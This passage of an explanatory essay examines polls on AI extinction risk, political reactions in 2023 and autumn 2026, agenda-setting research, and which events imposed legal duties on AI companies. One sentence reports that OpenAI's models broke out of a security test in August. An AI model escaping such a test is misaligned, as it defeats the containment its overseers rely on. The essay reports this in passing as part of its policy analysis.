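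### What would a calibrated public believe?

Nobody can score extinction forecasts, so the public's estimates have to be judged against the spread of expert estimates. A calibrated public would give much the same range of answers as the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, whose median answer was 5% and many of whom answered 10% or more.

Pollsters hardly ever ask the public for a probability. Karger and colleagues did so alongside their 2022 forecasting exercise, and the answer depended on how they asked. The median member of the public put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%, which looks well calibrated because it falls between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. When the researchers had people choose from a scale of odds, with examples of rare events for comparison, the median fell to about one in 30 million.

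Neither number clearly shows what people believed. Someone who answers 2% may only mean "unlikely", since there are few smaller whole percentages to choose from. The examples on the other scale may have led people to give lower answers. For a fair comparison, the public and the experts would need the same scale, deadline and description of the outcome.

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters said extinction was likely. If "likely" means a chance above 50%, far more voters than researchers expect extinction, since Grace and colleagues' figures on extremely bad outcomes imply that at most about one researcher in ten gave a chance of 50% or more. But if some voters used "likely" to mean "a real possibility", many researchers would have agreed with them. Pollsters can't tell which meaning voters intended when they use words instead of numbers.

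### Before and after September 2026

Pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before and after the September warnings to find out whether the warnings changed opinion. Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't help much, because the university reported no earlier figure. The university did repeat another question, on whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's daily lives.

The share who expected more harm rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September it was 53%. The two-point fall could be due to chance, but a large jump after Coxon's post would have shown up. Most of the rise therefore came before most Americans could have heard of him. Gallup's May survey (2026) also found that attitudes had become less favorable after two years of improvement.

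People could still have become more afraid of extinction without changing their view of AI in daily life, because a chatbot that helps with homework remains useful even if a future system might be deadly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats called the risks very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. The rising concern in YouGov's headline and Quinnipiac's flat result could both be correct, because the pollsters measured different things.

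Poll questions about the pace of AI don't make a good before-and-after comparison. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% said "too quickly" in February, and the Associated Press and NORC found that 64% said "too fast" in October. But Pew also recorded 16% as "not sure", while almost everyone in the October poll picked a speed. Among people who picked one, the share was 75% in February and about 65% in October. An editor could use the same two polls to report no change or a ten-point fall.

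YouGov has the longest polling record on extinction specifically. After 46% of respondents expressed concern in April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. A survey with nearly the same wording in late 2024, described in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, found 36%. Concern fell while AI systems were improving quickly, perhaps because the warnings of spring 2023 had dropped out of the news.

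By 2026 concern had risen again among liberals, but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023, while the figure for conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If news of the danger were the only cause, concern would probably have risen among conservatives too. President Trump opposes slowing AI down, so some people may have changed their minds about AI because of what they think of him.

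Comparing polls from 2023 and 2026 can't isolate the effect of one month's events, and even two polls a week apart would have trouble isolating the effect of one post. In August OpenAI had acknowledged that its models broke out of a security test. Companies were releasing new models, and candidates in the November midterm elections were arguing about data centres. Any of these could have raised concern, and much of the rise could be a sensible reaction to the security failure.

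Researchers could get around this by using a poll that was already under way when Coxon posted on 8 September. They could compare people who answered on the 7th with people who answered on the 9th, adjusting for differences between early and late respondents. Little else would have changed in two days. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI.

### One sentence in 2023

Politicians had paid attention to an earlier warning of extinction. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement included no probability or date. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed it, including Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

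On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. She introduced it as a warning from hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts, but did not say how many experts disagreed. She also proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the IPCC.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, quoted the same sentence on 26 October but presented it more carefully. He said people did not need to lose sleep over the risk, that experts were debating it and that some thought it would never happen. This was close to weight-of-evidence reporting, though he gave no numbers.

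A week later Sunak hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. In a declaration signed there, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the word "extinction".

Sunak met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and his office listed "existential threats" among the subjects they discussed. He announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement, but the timing alone doesn't show that one led to the other. The executives' private access to him may have mattered more than their public signatures, and both followed the success of ChatGPT. The statement's influence on von der Leyen is easier to establish, because she quoted it.

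The attention did not last. The hosts of the third summit, in Paris in February 2025, dropped "safety" from the title, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

### Autumn 2026

The warnings of September 2026 got a faster and more hostile response. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two days later Common Dreams quoted the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and testing.

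On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). In early November, Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

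The president's remarks are about different things, although reporters could describe them as him changing his mind twice. "Hoax" was a judgement about the forecast, while the two remarks in November were about the remedy, and a person can consistently accept light guardrails and reject heavy ones. The bigger change is from dismissing the danger in September to saying in November that it needs managing, although "bad elements" could mean fraud or cyberattacks as easily as extinction.

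Public opinion may have given Trump a reason to soften his tone. In the October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But he also had advisers, donors and intelligence reports, and a poll can't show what influenced him.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres had been calling for international oversight of AI since 2023, and the UN General Assembly had set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, so his November call can't be credited entirely to the September warnings.

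### Do journalists lead or follow?

Research on agenda-setting began during the 1968 presidential campaign, when Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what they thought the main issues were. In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), they reported that the voters' ranking of issues almost exactly matched the amount of news coverage each issue got.

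The match could have several explanations. Voters may have learned from the news which issues were important, editors may have covered the issues they knew readers cared about, or voters and editors may both have responded to the candidates' speeches and to events such as the Vietnam War.

Experiments have since confirmed that coverage can make people see an issue as more important. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder (1982) showed people secretly edited television news every day for a week. Viewers who saw extra stories about weaknesses in America's defences came to rate defence as a more important problem.

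In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on a chosen subject, such as immigration, in weeks picked by coin toss. Over the week, the extra social media posts on the subject equaled about 63% of a normal day's total. Events can't explain the difference, because the timing was random.

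Researchers can't easily assign politicians to read different newspapers, so most studies of political agendas rely on timing. They check whether last week's coverage helps predict this week's parliamentary debates, beyond what last week's debates predict. They also check the reverse. Stefaan Walgrave, Stuart Soroka and Michiel Nuytemans (2008) used weekly Belgian data from 1993 to 2000 and found that coverage influenced parliament more than it influenced the government. George Edwards and Dan Wood (1999) found that American presidents mostly reacted to the media and to events but could sometimes lead, especially on domestic policy.

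Timing can mislead, though. Newspapers preview hearings and summits, so coverage can come first even when politicians caused it. Much of the British coverage of AI in October 2023 was about a summit that Sunak had announced in June. A researcher who looked only at dates might conclude that the press had pushed him into holding it.

Autumn 2026 would be an even harder case. Trump's "hoax" remark followed heavy coverage of Coxon and prompted much more. Agenda-setting studies usually count mentions, so a president's ridicule raises a forecast's measured prominence as much as an endorsement would. A study of this period would need to record separately whether politicians mentioned extinction and whether they took it seriously.

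The best evidence that news coverage changes what governments do, and not just what politicians discuss, comes from natural disasters. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg examined about 5,000 of them in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007). The American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news events, which displaced coverage of it. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. Because the Olympics don't affect how serious a disaster is, the lack of coverage is the most likely explanation.

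News coverage probably has less influence on AI laws than on emergency aid. Sending relief is cheap and almost nobody opposes it, but AI companies may resist regulation, and a government that slows them down may worry about losing ground to China.

### Attention is not law

Politicians can easily give speeches, so separating the events that put a legal duty on AI companies from those that did not helps show whether their attention led to action.

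| Date | Event | Legal duty on AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Von der Leyen reads out the statement | No |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests | Yes, until Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley declaration | No |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act comes into force | Yes |
| September 2025 | California requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Yes |
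| October 2026 | Trump announces a task force | No |
| November 2026 | Guterres calls for a global framework | No |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, so the warnings of 2023 can't explain its origin, though they may have helped to shape it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried and failed to replace its binding rules for the most powerful models with self-regulation. A year of hearing about catastrophic risks may have made legislators less willing to give way, but ChatGPT's success and ordinary worries about bias and copyright were also reasons to keep the binding rules.

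California's governor signed the state's law a year before Coxon's post, when extinction was getting far less coverage. A few committed legislators and campaigners can get a law passed that most voters have never heard of. Attention may matter more for laws that powerful companies oppose, because politicians who vote against a well-known measure risk losing votes.

That risk depends on how much voters care as well as what they support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A politician can safely ignore that majority if most of it votes on other issues, as The Argument's 6% suggests it did in June. To test whether the September coverage changed the political agenda, pollsters would do better to ask voters again for their top two issues than to ask another question about concern.

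It is too early to judge the autumn's coverage by whether it led to laws. The EU took more than three years to turn a proposal into a law, and Guterres's deadline is November 2027. Reporters who covered the speeches can check by then whether any government has required companies to test their models, paid inspectors to examine the results and given those inspectors the power to stop a release.
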